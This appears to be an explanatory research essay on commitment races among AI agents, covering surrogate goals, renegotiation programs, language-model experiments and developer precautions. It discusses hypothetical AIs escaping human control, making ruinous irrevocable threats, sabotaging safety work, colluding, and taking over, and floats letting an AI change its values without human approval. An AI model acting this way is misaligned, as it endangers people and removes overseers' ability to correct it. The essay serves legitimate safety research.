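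An ordinary compromise doesn't have this property. In Chicken, Ana and Ben could toss a coin to decide who goes straight, and each would get 0 on average. But if each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects 1 from going straight, so neither wants to toss the coin. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives this as a reason to look for changes that help the players whatever they expected. Padding the cars so that a crash gives each driver -5 instead of -10 would be such a change, as long as both still drove as they would have without the padding.

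DiGiovanni and colleagues define an SPI for any kind of strategy. Let p be the pair of strategies that Ana and Ben would originally have used, and let Uᵢ(p) be the payoff that player i gets from them. Let f be a transformation that replaces each strategy with a modified one. Then f is an SPI if

Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for both players and for every possible p,

and at least one player does strictly better for at least one p. The definition contains no fair split, so Ana can keep the Nash principle and Ben the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle.

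### Threats against a harmless target

One way to build an SPI is to give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post a year later. Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea.

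Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain it with a dispute between businesses. Ana tells the AI agent that runs Ben's business to leave the local market, or she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him. A surrogate goal changes the dispute as follows:

1. Ben makes his agent care about preventing Ana from burning $100 of her own money. Burning it would cost her as much as the advertisements but would do him no harm.
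2. The agent becomes exactly as likely to give in to a threat to burn the money as to a threat to run the advertisements.
3. Ana learns this and threatens to burn the money.
4. If the agent gives in, the result is the same as before. If it refuses, Ana burns $100 and Ben's business is unharmed.

Suppose the agent gives in 40% of the time, and the advertisements would cost Ben $1,000. Without the surrogate goal, Ana carries out her threat the other 60% of the time, which costs Ben $600 on average. With it, the threats she carries out cost him nothing. Ana still gets her way as often as before, and she spends the same amount when the agent refuses.

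The agent has to treat both threats alike. If it gave in to money-burning only 20% of the time, Ana would go back to the advertisements. If it gave in 60% of the time, Ben would have made himself easier to coerce. Ana also has to believe that the agent really has the new goal.

Even then, she has no reason to switch, because the two threats work equally well. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests giving her a small discount. The agent could respond to a threat to burn $99 as it would to a threat to run $100 of advertisements, which would leave Ana slightly better off too. A larger discount could compensate a threatener who isn't sure the agent will keep its word. Ben could instead make his agent give in less often to the original threat, but that would change how it responds to real danger if Ana overlooked the surrogate goal.

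A threat-ignorer of the kind Parfit described also protects itself, but it leaves the threatener worse off, so a threatener has a reason to commit before anyone can become a threat-ignorer. Ana loses nothing when Ben adopts a surrogate goal, so she has no such reason to commit first. But Ben might do even better by ignoring her threats. An SPI improves on the strategies it starts from, and Oesterheld has pointed out that this alone doesn't justify choosing it over a different strategy.

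Surrogate goals also prevent only some of the waste from conflict. If both AIs in Kokotajlo's story had surrogate goals, their endless war might harm only things nobody else cared about, but they would still spend resources on it and have no deal.

### Testing surrogate goals on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They built 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, correcting its drafts by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, threatening either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

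They first had to make the models' ordinary behaviour usable. Some models never gave in to anything, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones. The researchers wrote longer instructions to correct both problems, then compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
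- **Three steps.** The model checked for a surrogate threat, translated any it found into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responded to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model that responded never saw the surrogate threat.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This was the same procedure, with a model specially trained for the translation step.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained GPT-3.5 further, using answers to ordinary threats as the correct answers to the matching surrogate threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing.

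A model should also ignore its surrogate goal when nobody is making a threat. Ben wouldn't want his agent to spend his money campaigning against an art installation that burned banknotes. The researchers therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but faced no threat.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change in behaviour when there was no threat |
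|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5%, or over 10% if the model couldn't reason in writing first |
| Three steps | Close second | 1% to 5%, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it matched the responses almost as well as fine-tuning and interfered less with everything else. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, its own answers worked better as training data than those from the more capable GPT-4.

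The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were well behind the best available by 2026. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many of the threats that the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models could also only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with some of its own, and it isn't obvious what the matching response to money-burning would be. Most importantly, the experiment had no threatener who had to decide which threat to make. The results suggest that an agent can act on a surrogate goal, but they aren't evidence that Ana would believe the agent had adopted one and change her target.

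### Programs that renegotiate

Another way to build an SPI works in program games, since the programs can read each other. Ana starts with whatever program she would have submitted anyway, called her default. She adds a renegotiation function, a rule that assigns to each outcome another that is at least as good for both players. Her renegotiation program then works like this:

1. Read Ben's program. If it isn't a renegotiation program, play the default against it.
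2. If it is, work out what would happen if the two defaults met.
3. Apply Ana's renegotiation function to that outcome, and check whether Ben's function gives the same result.
4. If it does, play Ana's part in the improved outcome. If it doesn't, do what her default would have done against his.

If both owners in the Scheduling Game had added a rule that turns any clash into a meeting in Slot 3, each would have got 1 instead of nothing. The rule has no effect when one assistant gives way.

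In a higher-stakes example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but then each tries to take over without any doomsday device.

Every renegotiation function that both players use produces an SPI, but Ana might worry that offering to renegotiate will make her look weak. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by assuming the players are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. Under this assumption, if the two programs don't end up renegotiating with each other, Ben's program treats Ana's renegotiation program exactly as it would treat her default. They find it implausible that Ben would respond differently to a feature that doesn't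 affect him.

Under that assumption, Ana can't lose by adding the feature. If Ben's program doesn't renegotiate, or would renegotiate to a different outcome, she gets the same as with her default. If their functions match, she gets at least as much. So if she prefers to renegotiate when her expected payoff is the same either way, she will always do so, and the same goes for Ben. The result holds even if their beliefs about each other's programs are wrong, which matters for agents that commit before they know each other.

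### What the players can guarantee themselves

However, the two renegotiation functions have to match exactly. If Ana proposes a meeting in Slot 3 and Ben proposes a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2, they get nothing, although either proposal would have been better for both of them. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. Like the disagreement over fairness, it can arise because each player prefers a different improvement.

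DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. If they don't overlap, the defaults stand. The players need to use the same rule, but they have no reason to fight over which one, because each can adjust its set to offset any bias in the rule.

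Ana must still decide which outcomes to put in her set. She can add any outcome that gives Ben no more than his lowest payoff on the Pareto frontier, the set of efficient outcomes, without giving him a reason to bargain harder. He could have got at least that much by conceding everything to her. She should add these outcomes only against programs that would otherwise leave her with something worse, because the shared rule might pick one of them over an outcome she prefers.

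If Ben does the same, each is guaranteed at least their own lowest efficient payoff. The proof requires a stronger version of the assumption about punishment, namely that Ben won't respond to Ana's additions by withdrawing outcomes that are better for her. This is what the guarantee gives them in several of the earlier examples:

| Situation | Payoffs after a clash (Ana, Ben) | Guaranteed payoffs |
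|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Concert game | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Pie, if a clash only means no deal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Pie, if a clash means a war that costs each side 1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the worked example, the guarantee adds nothing if a clash just means no deal. Ben taking the whole pie is an efficient outcome, so Ana's lowest efficient payoff is 0, and Ben's is 0 for the same reason. Ana and Ben would do much better with graded refusal, which preserved most of the pie's value.

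The guarantee becomes useful if a clash leads to a war that leaves each of them with −1. Conceding the whole pie still gives a payoff of 0, so each is guaranteed 0 and the clash ends in an ordinary failed negotiation instead of a war. (The prospect of war shifts the Nash solution, so Ana now claims 0.699, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle still allows her only 0.618 and they still clash.) Each is still guaranteed 0 if the war would leave them both with −1,000, because the guarantee depends on the payoff from surrendering, not on how bad the war would be.

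The concert game shows why the guarantee is no higher. Ana and Ben could get exactly their guaranteed payoffs, 2 and 1, from a lottery with three equally likely results: both go to Bach, both go to Stravinsky, or both stay home. Dropping the third result would give them 3 and 1.5. Both would be better off, but each would also get more than by giving in completely, so a player who expected this lottery after a clash would have less reason to give in. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players can always hold beliefs that leave them with only the guaranteed payoffs, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

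### When cheaper conflict leads to more conflict

Ana and Ben may demand more once they know that a clash will do them little harm, just as people with fire insurance may be less careful with matches. The earlier timing game, in which each player either commits to taking 8 of a pie of 10 or waits, shows how much damage this could do. Suppose each player originally loses 10 in a clash, and an SPI reduces that loss to zero.

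| | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the SPI | 0.2 | 4% | 4.4 |
| After the SPI, if they behave as before | 0.2 | 4% | 4.8 |
| After the SPI, if they adapt to it | 0.6 | 36% | 3.2 |

If the agents' behaviour stays the same, both gain 0.4. If they adapt to the lower cost of conflict, they clash nine times as often, and each ends up 1.2 worse off than without the SPI. The SPI still meets its definition because it improves the outcome of whatever strategies the agents choose, but they now choose worse ones.

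The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that agents could place on each other to prevent this. Under *participation independence*, Ana demands what she would have demanded if Ben had refused to take part in the SPI. Under *foreknowledge independence*, she demands what she would have demanded if she had known beforehand that he would refuse. Ana could meet the first condition but not the second. She might demand 60% whether or not Ben takes part, but only because she expected him to take part when she chose her demand. If she had known he would refuse, she would have demanded 50%.

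The Center considers the argument for participation independence simple, since it ensures that Ben's bargaining position is no worse than if he had refused. It is less sure whether agents also need foreknowledge independence. The timing game suggests they do. Suppose both players expect the SPI and therefore commit 60% of the time, whether or not the other takes part. They satisfy participation independence, and neither would gain by refusing, yet both get 3.2 instead of 4.4. If each committed only as often as it would against a player known to refuse, they would get 4.8.

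Outside a program game, Ben would struggle to verify either condition. A surrogate goal might make verification easier. If Ana's agent adopts the goal before choosing its demands, it cares about the surrogate target as much as the original one, so it has as much reason as before to avoid provoking threats. Ben then only has to verify that the agent has the new goal. But if somebody sets the demands first, knowing that any threats will be aimed at a harmless target, that person has little reason to keep the demands low.

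Another risk is that agents that refuse to take part in SPIs might bargain harder against agents known to use them. Ana can respond by offering her fallback only to agents that don't do this. But other agents may react to something as crude as whether she uses SPIs at all, because they worry that looking at finer details would let her exploit them. The program that guarantees the lowest efficient payoff is also vulnerable, because it offers its fallback to any program of the same general type, so a counterpart can renegotiate aggressively with little to lose. The Center expects that a conditional offer would fix this but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

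The proofs also assume that the players commit independently. In a commitment race, Ana might announce her program early to influence Ben's. The Center suggests in unpublished work that the main argument still holds in that case, but says this needs more careful checking.

### Improving every outcome at once

Making only the clash less harmful encourages higher demands. Ana and Ben could avoid this by improving every outcome in proportion, so that each choice has the same advantages as before. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) shows how to do this with promises that others can check afterwards from the players' actions. Courts and reputations can enforce such promises without anyone having to inspect the mind of an AI or a politician for a real change of goal.

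Their main device is a token game, in which the players write choices on pieces of paper and reveal them together. The choices have no effect of their own, but the players promise in advance to act on the result in a particular way. In the example, two countries dispute a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy:

| | Ben announces | Ben sends the navy |
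|---|---|---|
| **Ana announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana sends the navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

The countries could also claim the entire passage, including each other's established territory. Neither would do so by default, because an outcry would make it backfire. But if both claimed everything, one by navy and the other by announcement, the first would get 8 and the second −1. A suitable lottery over all these results turns every payoff v in the table into 0.6v + 2:

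| | Ben writes "announce" | Ben writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana writes "announce"** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **Ana writes "navy"** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

For example, the countries can produce 5 and 2 by giving the entire passage to Ana's navy two thirds of the time and to Ben's one third of the time. They can produce −4 each with a coin toss between two announcements and a naval war. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last cell, which doesn't fit their own formula.)

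The incentives are the same in both tables. In each, Ana does better by choosing the navy only if she is more than about 77% sure that Ben won't. If the countries play the token game as they would have played the original, each does at least as well whatever happens. An agent that follows the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky principle would play both games the same way, because neither principle depends on the units of utility. A utilitarian or egalitarian agent might play them differently if the token game scaled the two players' payoffs by different amounts.

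Token games often can't help where a commitment race is most likely. At an efficient outcome, neither player's payoff can rise without the other's falling, so the formula must leave both payoffs there unchanged. If the players might reach two different efficient outcomes by default, the formula must leave two of Ana's payoffs unchanged, and a straight-line formula can do that only if it leaves all of them unchanged. Chicken has this problem because "Ana gets her way" and "Ben gets his way" are both efficient.

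If players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can improve any inefficient outcome separately from the others. For example, a player might reveal its default by publicly planning to follow a forthcoming expert recommendation. But players must then consider again whether making conflict less harmful will change their defaults.

In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outsider. In the earlier game of Chicken, where each driver loses 10 in a crash, Ana and Ben would first sell the outsider a security and then write their moves on paper. If both write "straight", they both swerve in reality, and each pays 10 to the holder of the security. Each still loses 10, so their incentives are the same, but the holder gets 20 and nobody wrecks a car. If each would go straight 10% of the time, there is a 1% chance that the security pays out, so a buyer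 might give 0.2 for it. That equals the total the two drivers expected to lose from playing Chicken.

The buyer must be unable to influence the game, and the drivers shouldn't learn the price until the game is over, because they could infer from it how the buyer expects them to play. The losses must also be ones that money can make up for, which excludes much of the worst harm in wars.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how often various SPIs exist. They generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with random payoffs. The last column shows the share of games with an SPI in which the players would have to bargain over which SPI to use.

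| Type of SPI | Games with an SPI | Players must bargain over which to use |
|---|---|---|
| New goals for delegates | 6% | 3% |
| Token games | 9% | 35% |
| Token games with payments between players | 46% | 18% |

Payments make SPIs much more common, but in 71% of the games where payments make an SPI possible, only one player can gain. These figures come from games with random payoffs, which don't resemble a war, where one outcome is far worse than all the others. They are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how often real adversaries could use them.

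### Commitments that rule out an SPI

An agent can add a renegotiation clause before it knows whom it will meet. The clause doesn't require the agent to judge whether the other side's principle is reasonable, unlike an exception for reasonable principles it hadn't considered. With such clauses, the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example could keep their different definitions of bullying and still avoid the all-out war.

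But they would have to think of the clause in time. An AI that commits as hastily as they did may bind itself to inflict real damage, without allowing for a substitute. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this lock-out. The AI then can't adopt an SPI, even if it later understands that everyone would benefit. Each AI also needs a clause that lets it recognise the other's, which is harder if they wrote their clauses years apart and had never communicated.

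A cautious rule can have the same effect. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, to keep it from drifting from what they intended. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this problem by letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval when no human can be reached.

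Agents can also remove the incentive to use an SPI even when they are still able to use one. If Ana commits to a high demand because she expects a surrogate goal to protect her later, she can still adopt that goal, but Ben may refuse to redirect his threats toward it, since doing so would reward her for the higher demand. To keep his cooperation, she may have to adopt the surrogate goal before she makes any other bargaining commitment, which is difficult if she is already racing to commit.

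## How likely advanced AI systems are to fall into the trap

Real AI systems could end up like the pair in Kokotajlo's story, at war over two definitions of bullying, only if five conditions hold. Several systems of comparable power must bargain with each other, and they must be able to make binding commitments that the others believe. Their standards of fairness must differ. They must also commit before they have thought enough, and clash without a failsafe such as a safe Pareto improvement.

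Nobody has measured how likely any of this is, and people who disagree moderately about each of the five premises can end up far apart on the conclusion. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 3%. At 70% each it would be about 17%, and at 90% about 59%. Kokotajlo labelled the claims in *The Commitment Races problem* "weakly held", but added in 2020 that the problem was one of the most important things to be thinking about.

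### Several systems of comparable power

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to interact with each other more and more often. Software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances, and agents that act on their own have an advantage over systems that wait for a human. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni lists things they might bargain over: shares of computing power, legal settlements, payment for an AI's promise not to sabotage safety work, and the rules for a successor that two parties train together.

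Copies of one model come from the same training, so even millions of them may share one fairness standard. But even a few independent systems form many pairs. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and if each pair independently had a 1% chance of a permanent feud, the chance of at least one feud would be about 36%.

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that raw power will matter more than skill at bargaining. If Ben can reduce Ana's payoff by at most 0.1, no threat of his can make her give up more than that. The reader concluded that blackmail matters only between parties of similar strength, or where destroying is much easier than creating, and thought both conditions unlikely.

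Suppose Ana and Ben would otherwise fight over $10. If they are evenly matched and a long war costs each of them $3, each expects $2 from fighting, so a deal would save them $6 in total. If Ana would win 95% of the time in a short war that costs each of them 20 cents, she expects $9.30 and he expects 30 cents. A deal would then save only 40 cents in total, so it hardly matters whether they reach one. But if Ben could ruin most of the $10 before losing, a deal would again save them a lot, even though he is much weaker.

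Kokotajlo accepted that bargaining might matter little on Earth if one system got far enough ahead of the rest, though he still worried about acausal bargaining, where the other parties may be out of reach. The first premise therefore seems fairly likely to hold for commercial and legal disputes, in which nobody can simply take what they want. It is less likely to hold for a struggle over the whole future, which one side might win before any negotiation began.

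### Commitments that others can believe

People rarely carry out ruinous threats, but Kokotajlo argued that AIs might, mainly because an AI could bind itself just by altering its code. He added that some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than human ones. An AI might also care less about a reputation for standing firm, because it might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would take advantage of weakness. People do still make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no government can stop them.

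DiGiovanni suggests that AIs might make their commitments verifiable by using interpretability tools, which examine what goes on inside a model, or by handing their remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular theory of choice. In his model, he assumes for simplicity that every commitment is fully credible, though he expects that real ones often won't be.

A sceptic in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that an AI's code might not reveal everything about how it will act. Ana could throw away her steering wheel after arranging for a friend to jump in with a new one. If Ben suspects this, her commitment deters him less, but perhaps only slightly. With the payoffs in the earlier game of Chicken, he should keep going only if he is more than 82% sure that she has a spare wheel. Committing first can therefore be worthwhile even if others think the commitment is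 only probably real.

A better reason to doubt that current systems will fall into the trap is that a model's commitments are only as firm as its developer's, as long as the developer can retrain it or switch it off. Firmer commitments would require AIs that have escaped human control, or humans who deliberately give up control, perhaps by deploying an agent they can't recall. Either could plausibly happen, but making models more capable wouldn't be enough to bring it about.

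### Standards that differ

Developers of large language models write model specifications, which describe how they want the models to behave, and use them in training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, looked for gaps in these specifications. They started with 3,307 values that earlier research at Anthropic had found its Claude models expressing in real conversations. From pairs of these values they generated more than 300,000 requests that were hard to answer without favouring one value over the other, and gave them to 12 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. They scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it).

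In more than 220,000 of these scenarios, at least two models gave meaningfully different answers. In more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed. One scenario asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fairness to the poorer customers, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

These numbers are high partly because the researchers designed the scenarios to divide the models. The list of values came from Claude's conversations, and Claude models did most of the scoring, so both may be skewed. Zhang and colleagues can't tell how much of the variation comes from the specifications, because training data and other parts of the process also shape a model.

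Different values do not necessarily lead to failed bargains. Two agents can want quite different things and still agree that the Nash solution is the fair way to settle it, so neither has reason to accuse the other of bullying. Most of the stress test is therefore evidence that AI systems will have conflicting aims, and only indirect evidence that they will disagree about how to resolve them. The models in the test were also advising a user and had nothing of their own at stake.

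In a smaller but more relevant part of the study, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published specification. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three judges scored 0.42. If a pair of judges would agree half the time by chance, that score corresponds to agreeing 71% of the time. In one case, Gemini approved an answer that pushed back on the user's request, because under the specification, models should act like a conscientious employee. Claude called the same answer a violation, because the user had only asked the model to transform some text. This kind of disagreement, over whether someone has broken a shared set of rules, sets off mutual grim-triggering.

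A shared rulebook may also contradict itself. OpenAI's specification tells models to assume users mean well, which can conflict with its safety rules when someone asks for risky information that has legitimate uses. Five OpenAI models each violated the specification 5 to 13 times more often in the scenarios where models disagreed most.

Models also differ in how often they cooperate with copies of themselves. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which populations of a single model played a repeated game, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the size of the gap matters more than the ranking. Hammond and colleagues also warn that models trained on human text may pick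 up people's habit of judging fairness in their own favour.

However, language models that haggled over rice and soap nearly always agreed on a price, usually close to an even split when both sides knew everything. AIs trained on similar text may well share a sense of what is fair in simple cases. So this premise seems likely to hold when the parties' positions are unequal and the facts are complicated, but unlikely to when an even split is the obvious answer.

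### Committing too soon

One objection to the fourth premise is that an AI foolish enough to rush into a commitment would also fall for other arguments to "do this now, before it's too late", and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo replied that this would be nice, but that we shouldn't count on it. An agent could also fall into the trap without making any mistake in its reasoning. Most arguments for acting in a hurry are bad, but in the earlier timing game, committing at once was the better choice for anyone who thought the other player would probably wait.

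Kokotajlo saw several ways an early AI could become an agent that races to make commitments. Its developers might ask experts what rationality is and get a standard theory in which an agent always makes the best response to what others do. It might pick up such ideas from its surroundings while still immature. Or it might learn to reason this way because it works well when no other agents are around and often works when they are. By the time it could change itself into something more sophisticated, it might already be thinking about commitment races and be caught in their logic.

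Training could also make agents more likely to fall into the trap. If developers select agents for outperforming their rivals, each agent benefits when the others do worse. Hammond and colleagues suggest that such competition could favour vengefulness and spite, as evolution plausibly did in people. They cite an experiment in which repeated play and self-criticism made language models more aggressive bargainers. They also describe the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated traders entered a feedback loop that made prices fall sharply. Competition forces trading programs to act much faster than the people who oversee them, and bargaining agents under the same pressure would have little time to reflect.

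An agent has more choices than committing fully or doing nothing. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent that isn't ready can make a partial commitment, such as promising to follow a certain theory of choice later, and put off the rest until it knows more. It can also spend the time thinking, or shut off the channels through which it would learn of others' commitments, at the risk that the other side does the same.

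Kokotajlo proposed a similar policy, in which an AI keeps learning about the world but avoids thinking much about what hostile agents might do. He thought things might mostly work out if AIs were clever enough to adopt this policy before they learned too much about each other. The strength of the fourth premise therefore depends on whether an AI develops good judgement about bargaining before it becomes able to bind itself. If it does, it has a way to wait, but otherwise it may not realise that it should.

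### No failsafe

Even DiGiovanni, who leads the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on safe Pareto improvements, expects advanced AIs to use them by default. He argues only that this is not overwhelmingly likely, since an AI or its developers might rule them out by mistake. The AIs might also leave the option open but not act on it before the first conflict starts.

This makes the fifth premise the weakest of the five for mature systems, which could all see that everyone gains. But a failsafe usually works only if both sides have it. If two systems each had an independent 80% chance of having a compatible failsafe, the chance that both had one would be only 64%.

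Institutions might serve as another failsafe. Kokotajlo observed that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. If AIs that were only as good as humans at this took over the world, he thought the likeliest outcome by far was that they would talk, squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and end up with norms and a stable government. A critic replied that exploitation could be much worse among AIs than among people, because human exploiters have to keep their victims alive, working and not too rebellious, whereas an AI might demand that its victims build another AI loyal to it and let that AI take over.

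### Will intelligence solve it?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. His own answer is graded refusal, regardless of when the other side made its commitment. He developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational minds who knew this about each other would have to defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he expected them to find some way to avoid it. In that theory, an agent chooses as if it were settling what every copy of its reasoning will do. He recommends being just as suspicious of any theory in which the first agent to commit gets $9 out of $10, especially if it implies that the agent with less computing power should win.

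Kokotajlo largely agreed about agents that deserve to be called rational, but he worried about the AIs that people will actually build. He assigned much of the probability of a terrible conflict arising from AI development to two scenarios. In one, people build simple consequentialists, knowingly or not, and let them loose. In the other, AIs defer to humans about how to bargain, and so bargain no better than those humans would. An AI that learned from people without deferring to them could in principle become much better at it than they are.

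Kokotajlo also had a reason for optimism besides the agents' intelligence. Bullying benefits the bully only if enough of the agents it meets give in, and he expected many to have defences against exploitation, because real agents don't start out as pure consequentialists unless somebody builds them that way. People inherit such defences from evolution and culture, and AIs might acquire them from people. He also expected agents that understood commitment races to move away from pure consequentialism.

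But like graded refusal, such defences can't deter a bully that has already committed. Kokotajlo had suggested that an AI could use a built-in classifier to detect exploitation and refuse to go along with it, and another participant in the discussion raised this objection. Kokotajlo agreed that such an AI might end up very unhappy, although nobody would be exploiting it.

The computer scientist Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure that it has a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general theory of choice, even an informal one. He added that everyone else who had tried seemed to be stuck at roughly the same point. Perhaps there is no neat solution, and capable agents will try to win commitment races as cleverly as they can, or mix racing with trading.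 Kokotajlo conceded that there might be no simple algorithm that does well in a realistic world of many agents. He suggested that a wise person with good tools might outperform every existing formal theory, which would be a reason to look for solutions outside decision theory.

Soto doubts that superintelligent systems would all settle on compatible policies. He distinguishes tasks whose difficulty stays fixed, like beating a human at the board game Go, from tasks that get harder as the player improves, like beating a copy of oneself. He puts bargaining with equals in the second group, so it may stay hard for these systems even as they become more capable. Smarter agents can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but they can also find cleverer ways to get a slightly larger share for themselves. To conclude that they will cooperate, one has to assume that the first ability grows faster than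 the second.

The risk also depends on the agents' early beliefs. A young superintelligence has a reason to be stubborn if it thinks most other agents are simulating it and will adapt to whatever it does. If it then commits to being stubborn, it may not change its behaviour even when later evidence shows it was wrong.

One reader suggested a compromise to Soto, in which an agent always uses what it learns by calculation and relies on its earlier beliefs only when dealing with observations. Thinking harder would then never put the agent at a disadvantage. Soto thought that agents might disagree about what counts as calculation and what counts as observation. More seriously, he doubted that everyone would give up the advantage of ignoring some calculations. An agent could safely give it up if it were sure that everyone else had, but agents in a commitment race lack that assurance.

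Yudkowsky's case is strongest for a world in which nearly all capable agents resist exploitation and know this about each other. None of the other three gives a reason to expect racing in that world. They question whether AIs will get there from where they start, and an argument about ideal agents does little to answer that. Soto shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but not that it is improbable. Most of the danger seems to lie in the period when AIs can already make binding commitments but don't yet bargain well, and the length of that period depends partly on what developers do.

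### What developers can do now

Hammond and colleagues sort the dangers of many interacting AIs into three kinds of failure: miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion between agents that were supposed to compete. The trap is a form of conflict, and it fits best under commitment and trust, one of seven factors they say make these failures more likely. They list "rigidity and mistaken commitments" among the problems under that factor. They also emphasise that making each AI faithful to its owner won't prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge.

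The easiest precaution is not to build in punishment that can't be called off. Hammond and colleagues recommend exploring limits on AIs' power to commit and ways to keep humans involved in decisions. But AIs also need commitments to cooperate, as in the program that cooperates only with copies of itself, so it would be better to forbid only permanent commitments than to limit all of them. A willingness to punish defectors helps sustain cooperation, but vengefulness is a crude way to achieve this, and Hammond and colleagues would prefer punishments calibrated to avoid needless damage.

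Developers can also put off deciding whether an AI should follow the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining principle, and they may do better to leave that choice to a later system that understands the question. Kokotajlo thought that the AI could postpone the choice too, by not working out what hostile agents are likely to commit to until it had found strategies with very good properties. But other agents may commit in the meantime, and a surrogate goal may work only if the AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment.

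So it makes sense to delay the choice of demands but keep failsafes available from the start. Most of this would take little effort. DiGiovanni proposes a checklist of warning signs that AIs and their developers could consult before committing to anything that might rule out a safe Pareto improvement. He also suggests including good explanations of the idea in training data. A developer could go a little further and write a strong norm of impartial bargaining into a specification that outsiders can audit. That would give other AIs some idea of what to expect, though the stress test suggests that they might not all interpret the norm the same way.

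Finally, developers can test models against a varied population of other agents, as Hammond and colleagues recommend. They say companies develop and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon be dealing with each other. A test that used only copies of one model would have missed the failures in the concert game.

### Looking for rash commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to build tests aimed more directly at the trap. In February 2026 it held a workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely. Outside participants urged it to clarify more of the basic concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). The center published a research agenda that April.

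DiGiovanni's tests check for failures in both behavior and reasoning. A model might endorse an irrevocable commitment, perhaps at the user's request, that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement, or it might fail to suggest such an improvement when it would clearly help. Its reasoning might fail if it misunderstands safe Pareto improvements even when given the definition, rejects a good arrangement because it is confused about the other side's incentives, is overconfident about questions that experts still dispute, or makes a high-stakes decision without looking into its options despite having the time and tools to do so.

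The researchers plan to begin with ordinary conversations, move on to negotiations in which language models delegate to other agents, and then use more elaborate simulations, including a version of the strategy game Diplomacy. They also want to see whether giving a model reading material on the subject improves its behaviour. By the summer, the Center had posted a brief report on its first round of tests. A companion guide by DiGiovanni (2026), *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes the workflow, the next steps, and which behaviours he would count as clearly bad.

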